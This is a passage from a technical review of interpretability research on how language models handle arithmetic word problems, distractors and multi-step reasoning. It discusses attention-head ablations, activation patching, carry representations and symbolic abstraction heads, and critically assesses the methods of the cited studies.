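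Distractors may also disrupt more than one stage. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) varied the number of distractors and the length of the solution, and found that irrelevant sentences made models worse at both choosing the right steps and doing the arithmetic. The models made these errors in written solutions, where an early mistake could affect every later step.

### Scoring the attention heads

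Qu and Gomes next looked for the attention heads responsible. They went through written solutions in which the model had used the distractor and found the first sentence that contained the distractor's number. The first token of that sentence is their target, $t^*$. In o1-mini's solution to the kiwi problem, the sentence begins "However, on Sunday, 5 of these kiwis were smaller than average", so the target would be "However". For each head $h$, they calculated how much it raised the score of this token by reading the irrelevant clause:

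$$\text{score}_h = \sum_{p \in C} \alpha_h[r,p] \; W_U[t^*]^\top W_O^h V_p^h$$

Here $C$ is the set of tokens in the irrelevant clause, and $r$ is the position just before the target, from which the model predicts it. $\alpha_h[r,p]$ is the share of head $h$'s attention on token $p$. $V_p^h$ is the head's value vector for that token, and $W_O^h$ converts it into the vector that the head adds to the stream. Multiplying by $W_U[t^*]$ gives that vector's effect on the target's score, as in logit attribution. If 0.2 of a head's attention is on "smaller", and each unit of attention raises the score of "However" by 0.05, then "smaller" contributes 0.01 to that score.

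They did this for 720 wrong solutions. Between layers 23 and 36, 163 heads had a score above 0.0001, meaning that they pushed the model towards the sentence about the distractor. Another 134 had a score below −0.0001 and pushed against it. Qu and Gomes call the set compact, but they found that more than a quarter of the heads in these layers exceed the threshold, compared with 5.5 per cent in lower layers and 12.9 per cent in higher ones.

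Attention is a reasonable place to look here, because in *Lost in the Noise* (2026) a small reasoning model from Alibaba attended to distractors much more when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. But a word like "However" is a rough proxy for a decision to subtract five, and the score measures only a head's direct effect on the next token. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studied sign errors in mathematics, describes heads in a Gemma model that had zero direct effect but whose removal still changed the result, because they acted through later MLPs.

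### Removing and doubling the heads

Qu and Gomes tested the heads by multiplying their outputs by a constant in every forward pass while the model wrote its solution. Multiplying by 0 removes a head, and multiplying by 2 doubles its contribution. They removed heads on 4,752 clean problems that the model normally solves, and doubled the heads' contribution on distractor problems that it had got wrong. The table gives the fraction of correct answers.

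| Heads | Number | After removal (1 before) | After doubling (0 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push against the distractor | 134 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Push towards the distractor | 163 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Both sets | 297 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Random, from other layers | 135 or 297 | 0.98 | 0.19 (135 heads) |

Removing all 297 heads left the model almost unable to solve problems that contain no distractor, so these heads do more than react to irrelevant sentences. Qu and Gomes would expect this if the heads carry out the planning. They add that removing the heads that push towards the distractor does "7–8×" more damage than removing the others. The table doesn't support this, because removing the first set lowers accuracy by 94 points and removing the second lowers it by 53. Only the remaining accuracies, 0.06 and 0.47, differ by a factor of about eight.

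Doubling the heads that push against the distractor repaired about half of the wrong answers. Doubling random heads repaired 19 per cent, probably because almost any change will alter some borderline answers, and the sample contained only wrong ones. The gain over the control is 32 points. Doubling the heads that push *towards* the distractor also helped, which is harder to explain. Qu and Gomes reply that the score measures one narrow contribution, while doubling changes everything a head does throughout the solution. This is a fair explanation, but it also means that we can infer little from the two labels about what the heads do in general.

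Results in two other models were similar for removal and weaker for doubling. Removing the heads that push towards the distractor reduced accuracy to zero in Gemma-2-9B, whereas in Qwen2.5-14B removing the opposite set did so. Removing random heads left accuracy at 0.82 in Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen. Doubling the better set repaired 37 per cent of the failures in Gemma, against 22 per cent for random heads. In Qwen the figures were 26 and 21 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

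### What the random heads can rule out

The 297 selected heads all lie in layers 23 to 36, an average of 21 per layer, while the 297 random control heads are spread over the other 66 layers, an average of 4 to 5 per layer. If a layer loses only a few heads, the rest of that layer and later layers may compensate, as they did in McGrath and colleagues' experiments. Losing about 21 heads in each of 14 consecutive layers is much more disruptive, whatever those heads do. Middle layers may also be more sensitive in general. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the heads with the greatest effect on reasoning in one Qwen model are concentrated there.

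A stricter control would choose the same number of random heads from the same layers, as *Thought Anchors* (2025) did in a study of written reasoning. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) used both kinds of control for a simple copying task in GPT-2 small. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for a random head from anywhere in the model and 0.051 for a random head from the same layers. The stricter control made little difference there, and the planning heads might pass it too, though removing 297 heads together is a far bigger change than removing one.

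Huang also chose the heads on half the examples and tested them on the other half. Qu and Gomes chose theirs on distractor problems that the model got wrong, then doubled those heads on problems of the same kind, so a separate test set would make the figure of 0.51 more convincing. This objection applies less to their removal experiment, because it used problems without distractors.

A control also needs many random draws. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) removed three random heads from early layers of a 7B model, one at a time. Removing two of them had hardly any effect, but removing the third lowered the GSM8K score by 45 points. The paper therefore treats the 67-point drop from removing its target head as inconclusive. It recommends testing 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers and checking whether the model can still produce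 a properly formatted answer.

Setting a head's output to zero is an unnatural change. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses the same method on reasoning models and interprets a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely. Qu and Gomes's result likewise supports the claim that Llama-3.3-70B needs these heads for word problems, but it doesn't establish that the model needs them for planning.

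### Reading the mistakes

Qu and Gomes therefore examined what kind of mistakes the model made. They sampled 60 failures after removing the 297 heads and 60 after removing the same number of random heads. Two annotators read each problem and the model's solution without knowing which heads had been removed. A failure counted as a planning error only if both annotators agreed that the model had understood the problem but used the wrong operations or left some out. Planning errors made up 91 per cent of the failures after the selected heads were removed and 10 per cent after the random heads were removed.

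In one problem that appears in both samples, a fog bank takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city 42 miles wide, so it needs 5,572 minutes to cover the whole city. Without the random heads, the model divided 398 by 3 and multiplied by 42, but made a small arithmetic mistake and answered 5,570. Without the selected heads, it also divided 398 by 3 correctly, but then stated that the whole city would take 398 minutes.

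This is the most persuasive part of the argument about the heads, because it shows that the model was still producing readable solutions and could still do some arithmetic, so the low accuracy wasn't just a breakdown of language or format. But the comparison is uneven. Removing random heads caused failures in only about 2 per cent of problems, possibly ones where the arithmetic was already close to going wrong, whereas removing the selected heads affected nearly every problem. A badly damaged model might well leave out steps or copy a number from the question, whichever heads it had lost. To rule this out, the researchers would need to damage other layers until accuracy fell just as far, then classify those mistakes in the same way.

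### When the wording changes and the problem doesn't

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) looked inside models to find out why they also make mistakes when a problem is reworded without any added information. They took 677 GSM8K problems and either replaced the names or rewrote the numbers, for example "$5" as "5 dollars", leaving the correct answers unchanged. Mistral-7B went from a right to a wrong answer on 45.1 per cent of the problems, Llama-3 8B on 33.5 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B on 28.8 per cent. New number formats did more harm than new names in all three models. The percentages count only changes from right to wrong, so the net loss of accuracy could be smaller.

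Name changes are relevant to the first of Qu and Gomes's stages. If a model reliably discarded names before planning its operations, replacing Emma with Priya should make no difference. In Llama-3 8B, such changes made 23.5 per cent of the answers wrong. The models had written out their solutions, so the names could also have had an effect later, through that text. Still, the result suggests that a name may have an influence even when a probe fails to find it.

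Han and colleagues then took 60 failures from each model and replaced the states at the changed tokens with those from the original problem, one layer at a time. Replacing the states in at least one layer restored the right answer in 43 cases in Llama-3 8B, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. They call the failures "localized" in Llama, "distributed" in Mistral and "entangled" in Qwen, where removing MLP outputs repaired more answers than removing attention outputs. Adding a fixed correction to the internal states also worked best in Llama, where it repaired 12.2 per cent of the failures, compared with 7.2 per cent in Qwen and 5.2 per cent in Mistral.

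Qu and Gomes, by contrast, found a similar band of layers in all three of their models, including a larger Qwen2.5. The two studies changed the problems in different ways, and Qu and Gomes replaced every token of the question, while Han and colleagues replaced only the tokens that differed. Even so, the zero for Qwen is puzzling, because replacing all the changed tokens near the bottom of the model should be almost the same as restoring the original question, which should bring back the right answer in most cases. The patches might have failed because rewriting a number can shift the positions of the tokens after it. It therefore seems too early to conclude that Qwen's mistakes have no particular location. A better test would apply Qu and Gomes's patch of the whole question to these reworded problems, with both versions padded to the same length.

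## How numbers reach the answer position and how the result is calculated

In Llama-3 8B, the numbers in a word problem reach the answer position at layers 15 and 16, and in Llama-3.3-70B at layer 40. Bare sums such as "42 + 20 + 15 =" allow a closer look at this transfer because they contain no story to interpret. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) used such sums to find out how little communication between tokens a model needs, by blocking as much of it as they could while the model still gave the right answers.

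### Averaging away the other numbers

The obvious way to block communication is to switch off attention between tokens in the lower layers, but then the model solved none of the problems. The lower layers probably also do general work that needs some context, such as registering that 20 is the middle number of a sum. The researchers therefore let these layers run normally and replaced each token's state with an average:

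$$\tilde{h}_t = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\,h_t(x') \mid x'_t = x_t\,\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $h_t(x')$ is the residual stream at that position, after the blocked layers, when the model reads another prompt $x'$. The average covers prompts of the same form that have the same token at position $t$ but different numbers elsewhere. In "42 + 20 + 15 =", the state at "20" becomes the average of the states at "20" in "7 + 20 + 88 =", "61 + 20 + 3 =" and so on. This average still encodes the 20 and its place in the sum, but nothing specific to 42.

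Above these layers, Mamidanna and colleagues restricted attention directly. For a few layers the last token could attend to all the others, which could attend only to themselves. After that, the last token could attend only to itself too. (Every token could always attend to the marker at the start of the text, because the model breaks down without it.)

Llama-3 8B normally solves 99.4 per cent of additions of three numbers between 0 and 100. The researchers restricted the model by averaging the states after layers 0 to 14 and letting the last token read from the other tokens only in layers 15 and 16. The restricted model still solved 99.5 per cent of the problems that the unrestricted model solves, a fraction called faithfulness. Extending the averaging by one more layer ruined the model's accuracy.

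The restricted model kept 95.5 per cent accuracy with only five of the 64 attention heads in layers 15 and 16. Of those five, one head in layer 16 attends mainly to the first number, and two in layer 15 attend mainly to the second and third respectively.

The researchers also tested the full model, blocking the last token from attending to the other tokens in one layer at a time. Blocking it in layer 15 greatly reduced performance on every task, and blocking it in layer 16 did so on all but two. Blocking it in layer 13 also hurt performance on A − B − C and A − B + C. The researchers do not explain why, given that the restricted model solves A − B − C almost perfectly without any exchange between tokens in that layer.

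The averaging may explain this. Only the numbers vary between the averaged prompts, so the average at the last token still contains the operators. Cutting attention in layer 13 could remove an operator that the averaging preserves. That would fit the claim by Cheng and colleagues that the operation arrives at layers 13 and 14, but it wouldn't explain why A − B was unaffected. For the same reason, the main experiment shows that the numbers don't need to reach the answer position before layer 15, but it doesn't show whether the operation arrives earlier than the numbers or at the same time.

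### Where the restricted model fails

The researchers found these layers using A + B + C and then tried the same restrictions on other tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the full model and the fraction of its correct answers that the restricted model also got right.

| Task | Llama-3 8B, full | Fraction kept | Llama-3.1 8B, full | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
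| A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| A + B | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.953 | 0.771 |
| A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.503 |

The low figure for A − B + C is weak evidence about how numbers reach the answer position. Llama-3 8B gets most of these problems wrong even without the restrictions, and Llama-3.1 8B, which solves them, also solves them under the restrictions. Multiplication is a more serious exception. Llama-3 8B is good at it without the restrictions but loses more than a quarter of its correct answers under them, so the model probably needs some exchange between tokens that the restrictions block.

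Oddly, adding two numbers is harder for the restricted model than adding three. But the model kept every correct answer when the prompt read "The sum of A and B is", with numbers in place of the letters. The prompt's format evidently matters more here than the difficulty of the sum.

The restricted model failed almost completely on word problems and code. The fraction kept was 0.005 for "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have" and 0.020 for a problem in which John gave cookies away. For two short Python programs, it was 0.001 and 0.020. The full model was at least 99 per cent accurate on each of the four tasks. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that a model needs further components to understand a story or a program.

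The numbers might also reach the answer position indirectly. In "Emma has 5 apples", the lower layers might copy the 5 to the token "apples", and the answer position might read it from there. Averaging would delete that copy, because it preserves a number only at that number's own token. The model could then fail even if it had processed the story correctly. Testing this would require averaging some tokens and leaving others unchanged.

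The transfer also takes more layers in older models. Pythia-6.9B needed seven layers and GPT-J-6B needed eight, both starting at layer 9, and they still kept only 62 and 65 per cent of their correct additions. Baeumel and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B solved at most 12 per cent of problems with three numbers. In 62 per cent of these problems, no more than one of the numbers became the top token in an attention output. The researchers suggest that too little information reached the answer position. This is weak evidence, because the same measure often missed a number in two-number sums that the model solved.

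### Partial sums

Mamidanna and colleagues' main result is that the model can compute 42 + 20 + 15 entirely at the last token from the three separate numbers, which counts against the idea that it adds as it reads. To add 42 and 20 at the token "20" and store 62 there, the model would need the 42 to reach that token. The model still answers 77 when averaging removes the 42 from that position in the lower layers and the limits on attention keep it out in the higher layers.

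An unrestricted model might still store partial sums without depending on them, but the attention heads make this less likely. The full model also has heads that read the first, second and third numbers directly, and a head that reads 42 would be of little use if the partial sum, 62, were already stored at the next number. So for bare sums, the numbers seem to reach the answer position separately. This method can't settle the question for word problems, where the patches between Emma's and Tom's problems remain the best evidence.

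A model can also form partial results at the answer position, in successive layers. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, looked for these results in the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, using expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2). They inserted a state from one expression into another made up only of zeros, such as 0 + (0 − 0). If the model then produces a 4, the 4 must come from the inserted state.

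Only the numbers themselves were recoverable at the number tokens. Intermediate and final results appeared at the last token, from about layer 31. In some kinds of expression, the intermediate result faded as the final one grew stronger, possibly because later layers used it to compute the final one.

To test this, Li and colleagues disabled two groups of 32 attention heads while the model worked on (a − b) + (c − d). One group feeds the MLP in layer 33, where the two differences mostly appear, and the other feeds the MLP in layer 36, where the final result does. The table shows how often they could still recover each value.

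| Disabled heads | a − b | c − d | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 36% | 81% |
| Those feeding layer 33 | 27% | 21% | 26% |
| Those feeding layer 36 | 47% | 42% | 21% |

Removing the heads for layer 33 degrades both differences and the final result, while removing those for layer 36 degrades only the final result. We would expect this if the model calculates the differences first and then adds them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the heads for layer 33 carry the original numbers, and later layers may also use those directly. The differences were recoverable less than half the time, so either the method often fails to detect them or the model often calculates the result without them.

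### Four accounts of the calculation

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) had already shown that early MLPs process the numbers and operators at their own token positions, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and late MLPs compute the result. They believed theirs was the first study to apply mechanistic interpretability to mathematical reasoning. Later work has tried to explain how the late MLPs do the calculation.

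Nikankin and colleagues explain it with their bag of heuristics, which involves about 1.5 per cent of the MLP neurons in each layer. Besides neurons for ranges of results, it includes some that respond to a remainder, such as totals ending in 5, and others that respond to a pattern of digits. Take 36 + 59, with four invented neurons that each raise the scores of some answers:

| The neuron responds to | 85 | 94 | 95 | 96 |
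|---|---|---|---|---|
| a total between 90 and 99 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a total ending in 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a number in the thirties plus one in the fifties | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| an odd total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the scores | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The model answers 95, although no neuron responds to that number alone. Real neurons are much less selective than those in this simplified example. One in layer 30 mostly raises "5", "05" and "005", and the researchers classify it as responding to results between 4 and 6, but 948 and 891 are also among the ten numbers it raises most. Such errors have little effect on the answer as long as other neurons don't make the same ones.

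A neuron can respond to a range of totals without receiving the total as an input, because a rough total is enough and the neuron can compute one itself. If one part of the residual stream grows with the first number and another grows with the second, a neuron that adds the two parts will respond more strongly to larger totals. The last digit is harder to compute because it goes from 9 back to 0 while the total keeps growing.

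Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a representation that would solve this problem in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as helices. A number's position along the helix gives its size, and its position around it gives its place in a repeating cycle. For a cycle of length $T$, the position of a number $a$ on the circle is

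$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)$$

With $T = 10$, numbers that share a last digit share a position. The number 36 lies six tenths of the way around the circle and 59 nine tenths. Adding the two angles gives one and a half turns, which ends at the halfway point, the position of 5. The researchers call this the Clock algorithm because adding hours works the same way. Ordinary decimal notation also fits their definition, with cycles of length 10, 100 and so on.

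A model could add using only the sizes of the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark can only conjecture why it also uses circles, but their preliminary results suggest that GPT-J represents size too noisily for accurate sums.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). One path estimates the size of the total, and the other handles the exact digits. Part of the exact path works like a lookup table. For example, one feature (a recurring pattern of activity inside the model) responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

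If the rough path places the sum of 36 + 59 between 88 and 97, and the exact path gives a last digit of 5, only 95 fits both. The model therefore gets the right answer even though neither path determines it alone. The rough path can be off by several units without causing a mistake, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

These accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to totals in the nineties could belong to the rough path, and one that responds to totals ending in 5 could belong to the exact path and get its information from a circle of length ten. The accounts differ mainly on how organised the calculation is. The Clock algorithm is a single procedure, while a bag of heuristics can work without an overall plan.

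Baeumel and colleagues' readings from GPT-NeoX-20B offer some support for the idea that the model makes a rough estimate. For additions with larger numbers, the top number in the attention output was much closer to the right answer at layer 28 than at earlier layers, and the correct result rose towards the top of the ranking at around layers 35 to 40. In subtraction, a similar improvement appeared at layers 23 and 26, and the correct result at about layers 35 to 38. A rough estimate therefore seems to be readable well before the exact answer, although it could come from an unfinished calculation rather than a separate path.

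### The same neurons for symbols, stories and code

Nikankin and colleagues studied bare arithmetic, so the neurons they found might play no role in word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for the same neurons in bare expressions, word problems and Python code. They tested Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on all four basic operations.

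Linear probes trained to read the answer from the last token in Llama-3 8B first passed 50 per cent accuracy at layer 19 for all three kinds of prompt. Within each of the smaller models, the layer was also the same for all three kinds. A story takes more interpretation than "5 + 3 =", yet the answer becomes readable at the same depth. This is consistent with the model converting different inputs into a common form before it calculates the answer.

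They then ranked the neurons from layer 16 upwards by how much replacing each one changed the answer, separately for each kind of prompt, and kept those that ranked highly for all three. When they replaced all other MLP neurons in these layers with average values, these shared neurons recovered nearly all of the model's performance in addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Disabling only the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

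The experiment left attention and the lower layers intact, so it shows only that different kinds of prompt share the late calculation. The results of Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that they don't share the earlier route, since a route that is enough for bare sums fails for stories and code. The operation and numbers may therefore reach largely the same calculating neurons in different ways depending on the kind of prompt, which is roughly what the claim of abstraction before computation requires.

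Naganna and colleagues also argue that these neurons explain why a model can solve a calculation in one format and fail in another. Llama-3 8B, for example, solved 96.9 per cent of multiplications in Python but 65.3 per cent of those in word problems. For prompts the model got wrong, they replaced the activity of the shared neurons with activity from a correct run on the same numbers in another format. This repaired more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Replacing the activity of random neurons repaired almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the activity of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

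That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. In a correct run, the late neurons push the output towards the right answer, so transplanting their activity may simply transplant the answer. The repair would then succeed whatever had caused the failure, even if the model had extracted the wrong numbers from the story and the late neurons were working properly. The experiment does show that neurons active in one format have the right effect on the output in another.

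The neurons' roles also vary somewhat across the three formats. The researchers sorted the neurons into families of heuristics, such as ranges and remainders, and a neuron can belong to several. On average, only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons belonged to exactly the same families in all three formats, though the partial overlap was well above chance. Addition was the most consistent at 53.9 per cent and multiplication the least at 20.1 per cent.

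### Carries as a noisy quantity

Column-by-column addition of multi-digit numbers usually starts on the right, because each column may pass a carry to the next. A language model writes the leftmost digit first, so it needs the carry from the columns to the right before it has written their digits. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how Alibaba's Qwen3-4B handles this. The model writes one digit per forward pass, so it has to calculate each digit in a single pass.

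In 123 + 392 + 136, the digits in the hundreds column add up to 5, those in the tens column to 14 and those in the units column to 11. Wen and colleagues combine the columns to the right of position $p$ into what they call the carry potential:

$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \geq 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j}$$

where $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right. For the hundreds digit, this is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the carry, 1, so the digit is 5 + 1 = 6. The full answer is 651.

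They propose that the model holds a noisy estimate of this quantity and in effect rounds it down. With a potential of 1.51, a small error doesn't change the carry. With 0.98, which arises when the next two columns add up to 9 and 8, overestimating by 0.02 produces a false carry. Mistakes should therefore be common near whole numbers and rare halfway between them.

The model's mistakes on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers followed this pattern. The best fit put the standard deviation of the noise at about 0.05, which implies a mistake in roughly a third of cases at a potential of 0.98. The formula accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in how often digits were off by one.

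The researchers also pushed the final layer's state along the direction from a typical "4 with a carry of 1" to a typical "5 with a carry of 2", two cases with the same column sum. A large enough push changed the output from 4 to 5, and states near the boundary between the two needed a smaller push. The researchers then recalculated digits from probes for the column sum and the carry, and 86.7 per cent were correct. Most of the errors came from the carry, since supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0 per cent, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 per cent.

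This resembles the rough path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where an approximate quantity limits the possible answers and something more exact determines the digit. But nearly all the evidence comes from the final layer, after the calculation is finished. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't located the parts of the model that produce the column sum or the carry.

### The whole result before the first digit

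A model that writes digits one at a time might calculate only the first digit in its first pass. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemma4-12B calculates more than the first digit in that pass. The model accepts text and images, and they gave it additions and subtractions in both forms. The problems used numbers below 100, such as 17 + 35 and 91 − 39, which both equal 52.

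Researchers trained 22 directions at layer 43 of 48, at the position just before the answer's first digit, so that swapping the model's state along them between two problems would also swap the answers. This worked in 69 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the type of problem. They then split the directions into 9 that affect the next digit's score and 13 that the output matrix does not map to any digit.

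In one experiment, the model was about to answer 31 when the researchers set the 9 directions to their values for 52 and the other 13 to their values for 57. The model wrote 5, the first digit of both numbers, and then usually 7. Across many such cases, the complete answer matched the number used for the 13 directions 69 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when their values came from an unrelated number. The first pass had therefore stored information about the second digit, which the next pass could read through attention. Mistral's Ministral-3-14B showed the same behaviour.

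This partly addresses a concern about answers that span several tokens. At least for two-digit numbers, a measurement taken before the first digit may capture a result the model has already fully calculated.

The directions were also largely the same for addition and subtraction. Applying the directions from one operation to the other retained 77 per cent of the effect when the problems were both text or both images. Applying them across text and images, with the same operation, retained only 53 per cent, but rotating and rescaling the directions raised this to 91 per cent. So by layer 43, the model represents 52 in much the same way however it arrived at it. Quite different calculations could end in the same representation, so this doesn't show that the model uses the same method each time.

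The study also found a limit to the helix account. The 11 directions that best matched repeating cycles recovered 84 per cent of the effect of the full set in Llama-3.1 8B, but only 23 per cent in Gemma4-12B. Cycles may therefore be central to arithmetic in the Llama model but fairly marginal in the Gemma model.

### What "computation" can mean

The Clock algorithm, two parallel paths and a bag of heuristics would all count as a late stage of computation, provided that the neurons involved act on operands that have already reached the answer position. A model may also use different methods for different operations. For instance, the restricted model did worse on multiplication, and neurons were less consistent across formats for that operation.

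If many neurons contribute over many layers, there may be no single layer where calculation begins. For Llama-3 8B, Cheng and colleagues put the start around layer 18. Naganna and colleagues' probes passed 50 per cent at layer 19, while Mamidanna and colleagues found the right answer consistently among the top three tokens only from about layer 24. These figures are compatible, because a patch or a probe can detect a partly formed result that doesn't yet score highly as a token. Where computation starts therefore depends on how complete a result must be to count, so findings that differ by a few layers don't necessarily conflict.

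## Tasks other than arithmetic, and how much work fits into one pass

In a word problem, it is easy to tell the operation from the values it works on. Other questions also combine operations with values. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to apply two relations, and it needs the name John Lennon along the way. A representation of "spouse of" would be an abstraction, like the addition in Emma's problem, whereas a representation of John Lennon is an intermediate result, like a partial sum. Either could appear in lower layers than the answer, but only the representation of "spouse of" would extend the claim about abstraction beyond arithmetic.

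### Two rules from five examples

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, gave four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 15 two-step tasks without naming the steps. A prompt might show five pairs such as "hot" and "Cold" and end with "fast". The model should answer "Slow", the opposite with a capital letter, and the intermediate answer "slow" appears nowhere in the prompt. Other tasks ask for the French name of a landmark's country, or for the capital of the last country in a list.

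The researchers separate learning a rule from applying it:

$$\theta = \mathcal{A}(S), \qquad y = f(x;\theta)$$

Here $S$ stands for the examples, $\theta$ for a vector that summarises their rule, $x$ for the new word and $y$ for the answer.

To study how the models learn the task from the examples, they blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer upwards and varied the layer where the block started. When it started at the bottom layer, the models couldn't know the task, and when it started high up, they answered "Slow". In between, they often answered "slow", as if they had picked up the rule to give the opposite but not yet the rule to capitalize it. A model that learned both rules together would go straight from useless answers to "Slow" as the block started higher. However, "slow" is also the ordinary way to write the word, so a model with only a vague impression of the whole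 task might produce it too.

The second experiment is better evidence of abstraction. The researchers averaged the residual stream at the last token over 100 prompts for the same two-step task, which removes the particular words and leaves what the prompts share. They inserted this average into prompts that contain no examples and tested each step separately:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{accuracy after patching} - \text{accuracy without examples}}{\text{accuracy with five examples} - \text{accuracy without examples}}$$

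A strength of 1 means that the patch works as well as five examples. The average strength was 0.66 across only six of the tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. Across all 15 tasks, it was about 0.60 in that model and 0.48 in Mistral-7B, and individual values vary widely.

| Two-step task | Step tested | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite, then capital letter | opposite | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| | capital letter | 0.24 | 0.35 |
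| Last item of a list, then capital letter | last item | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| | capital letter | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Country of a landmark, then French | country | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| | French | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Yang, Li and colleagues suggest that the second step may be entangled with the result of the first, but much of the pattern has a simpler explanation. If the patched state carries both rules, the model will turn "fast" into "Slow", which is wrong on a test of capitalization alone, where the correct answer is "Fast". Picking the last item from a list of one changes nothing, so capitalization transfers almost perfectly in that case. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the state lacks the rule. A high score for "opposite" is more informative, because it suggests that in at least one layer the state carries that rule without the capitalization rule. But each step's score comes from its best layer,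 so the scores can't show which rule comes first.

To study how the models apply the rules, the researchers projected the last token's states onto the vocabulary. The halfway answer peaked in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later. This shows an intermediate result, not an abstraction, and nobody changed the states to test whether the model uses it. In many tasks the halfway answer is the more common word ("slow" rather than "Slow", or "Peru" rather than "Pérou"), so the projection might favour it for that reason alone. This objection applies less to the list tasks.

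### Variables in place of words

Word order alone can define a rule. In the sequence "lamp dog lamp, tree spoon tree, cup road", the next word should be "cup", because each group of three follows the pattern ABA. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3 70B on this pattern and on ABB, using random words. It got 95 per cent right, and the researchers attribute this to three groups of attention heads:

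- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, turn words into variables. At the third word of each example, they find the earlier word that matches and pass on its position instead of the word.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work on the variables. At the last position, they look back at the third words and predict which variable comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, turn the variable back into a word by looking it up in the unfinished example.

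The main causal test resembles the cross-prompt patches between Emma's and Tom's problems. It uses pairs like this one:

| Prompt | Examples | Unfinished example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | lamp dog lamp, tree spoon tree | cup road | cup |
| ABB | dog lamp lamp, spoon tree tree | road cup | cup |

The third word of each example is the same in both prompts, but it repeats the first word in the ABA prompt and the second word in the ABB prompt. If a patch from the ABB prompt carries only the variable, the ABA prompt should continue with its own second word, "road". That answer is wrong for both original prompts, just as 18 was wrong for both Emma's problem and Tom's. The patches had this effect in early layers at the third words and in middle layers at the last position. A separate test that swapped "cup" and "road" but kept the rule had its effect in later layers, where the model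 should be handling words again.

Removing the highest-scoring heads of any group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. As a control, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, and had to remove nearly all of them to do similar damage. Unlike Qu and Gomes's controls, which came from other layers, this one rules out the possibility that the layers are merely sensitive to losing heads. But the lowest-scoring heads may do very little in general, so removing random heads from those layers would have been a stricter test.

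This is the clearest abstraction in any of the tasks outside arithmetic, although the outputs of the first two groups still contained traces of the particular words. Yang, Campbell and colleagues think these traces might explain why the content of a problem can affect how well a model reasons about its form.

Models can also solve such a task without abstraction. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch on the same two patterns. They tested for variables by taking the state at the third word, subtracting the average state for one role and adding the average for the other:

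$$z \leftarrow z - \hat{e}_A + \hat{e}_B$$

If the model relies on variables, its answer should flip to what the other rule requires. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the answer flipped in 5 per cent of cases when the training data contained two rules, and in 95 per cent when it contained ten. In another experiment, each word appeared in only one role during training. The models scored near the maximum on ordinary test problems, but their answers almost never flipped, so they had probably learned which words go with which role.

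The trained models also had symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two groups. Instead, the residual stream at the last position gradually rotated, bringing the right word into the part of the stream that determines the output. Even networks without attention showed the same flips. The first stage may therefore be more general than the mechanisms that follow it in Llama-3 70B.

### Questions with two hops

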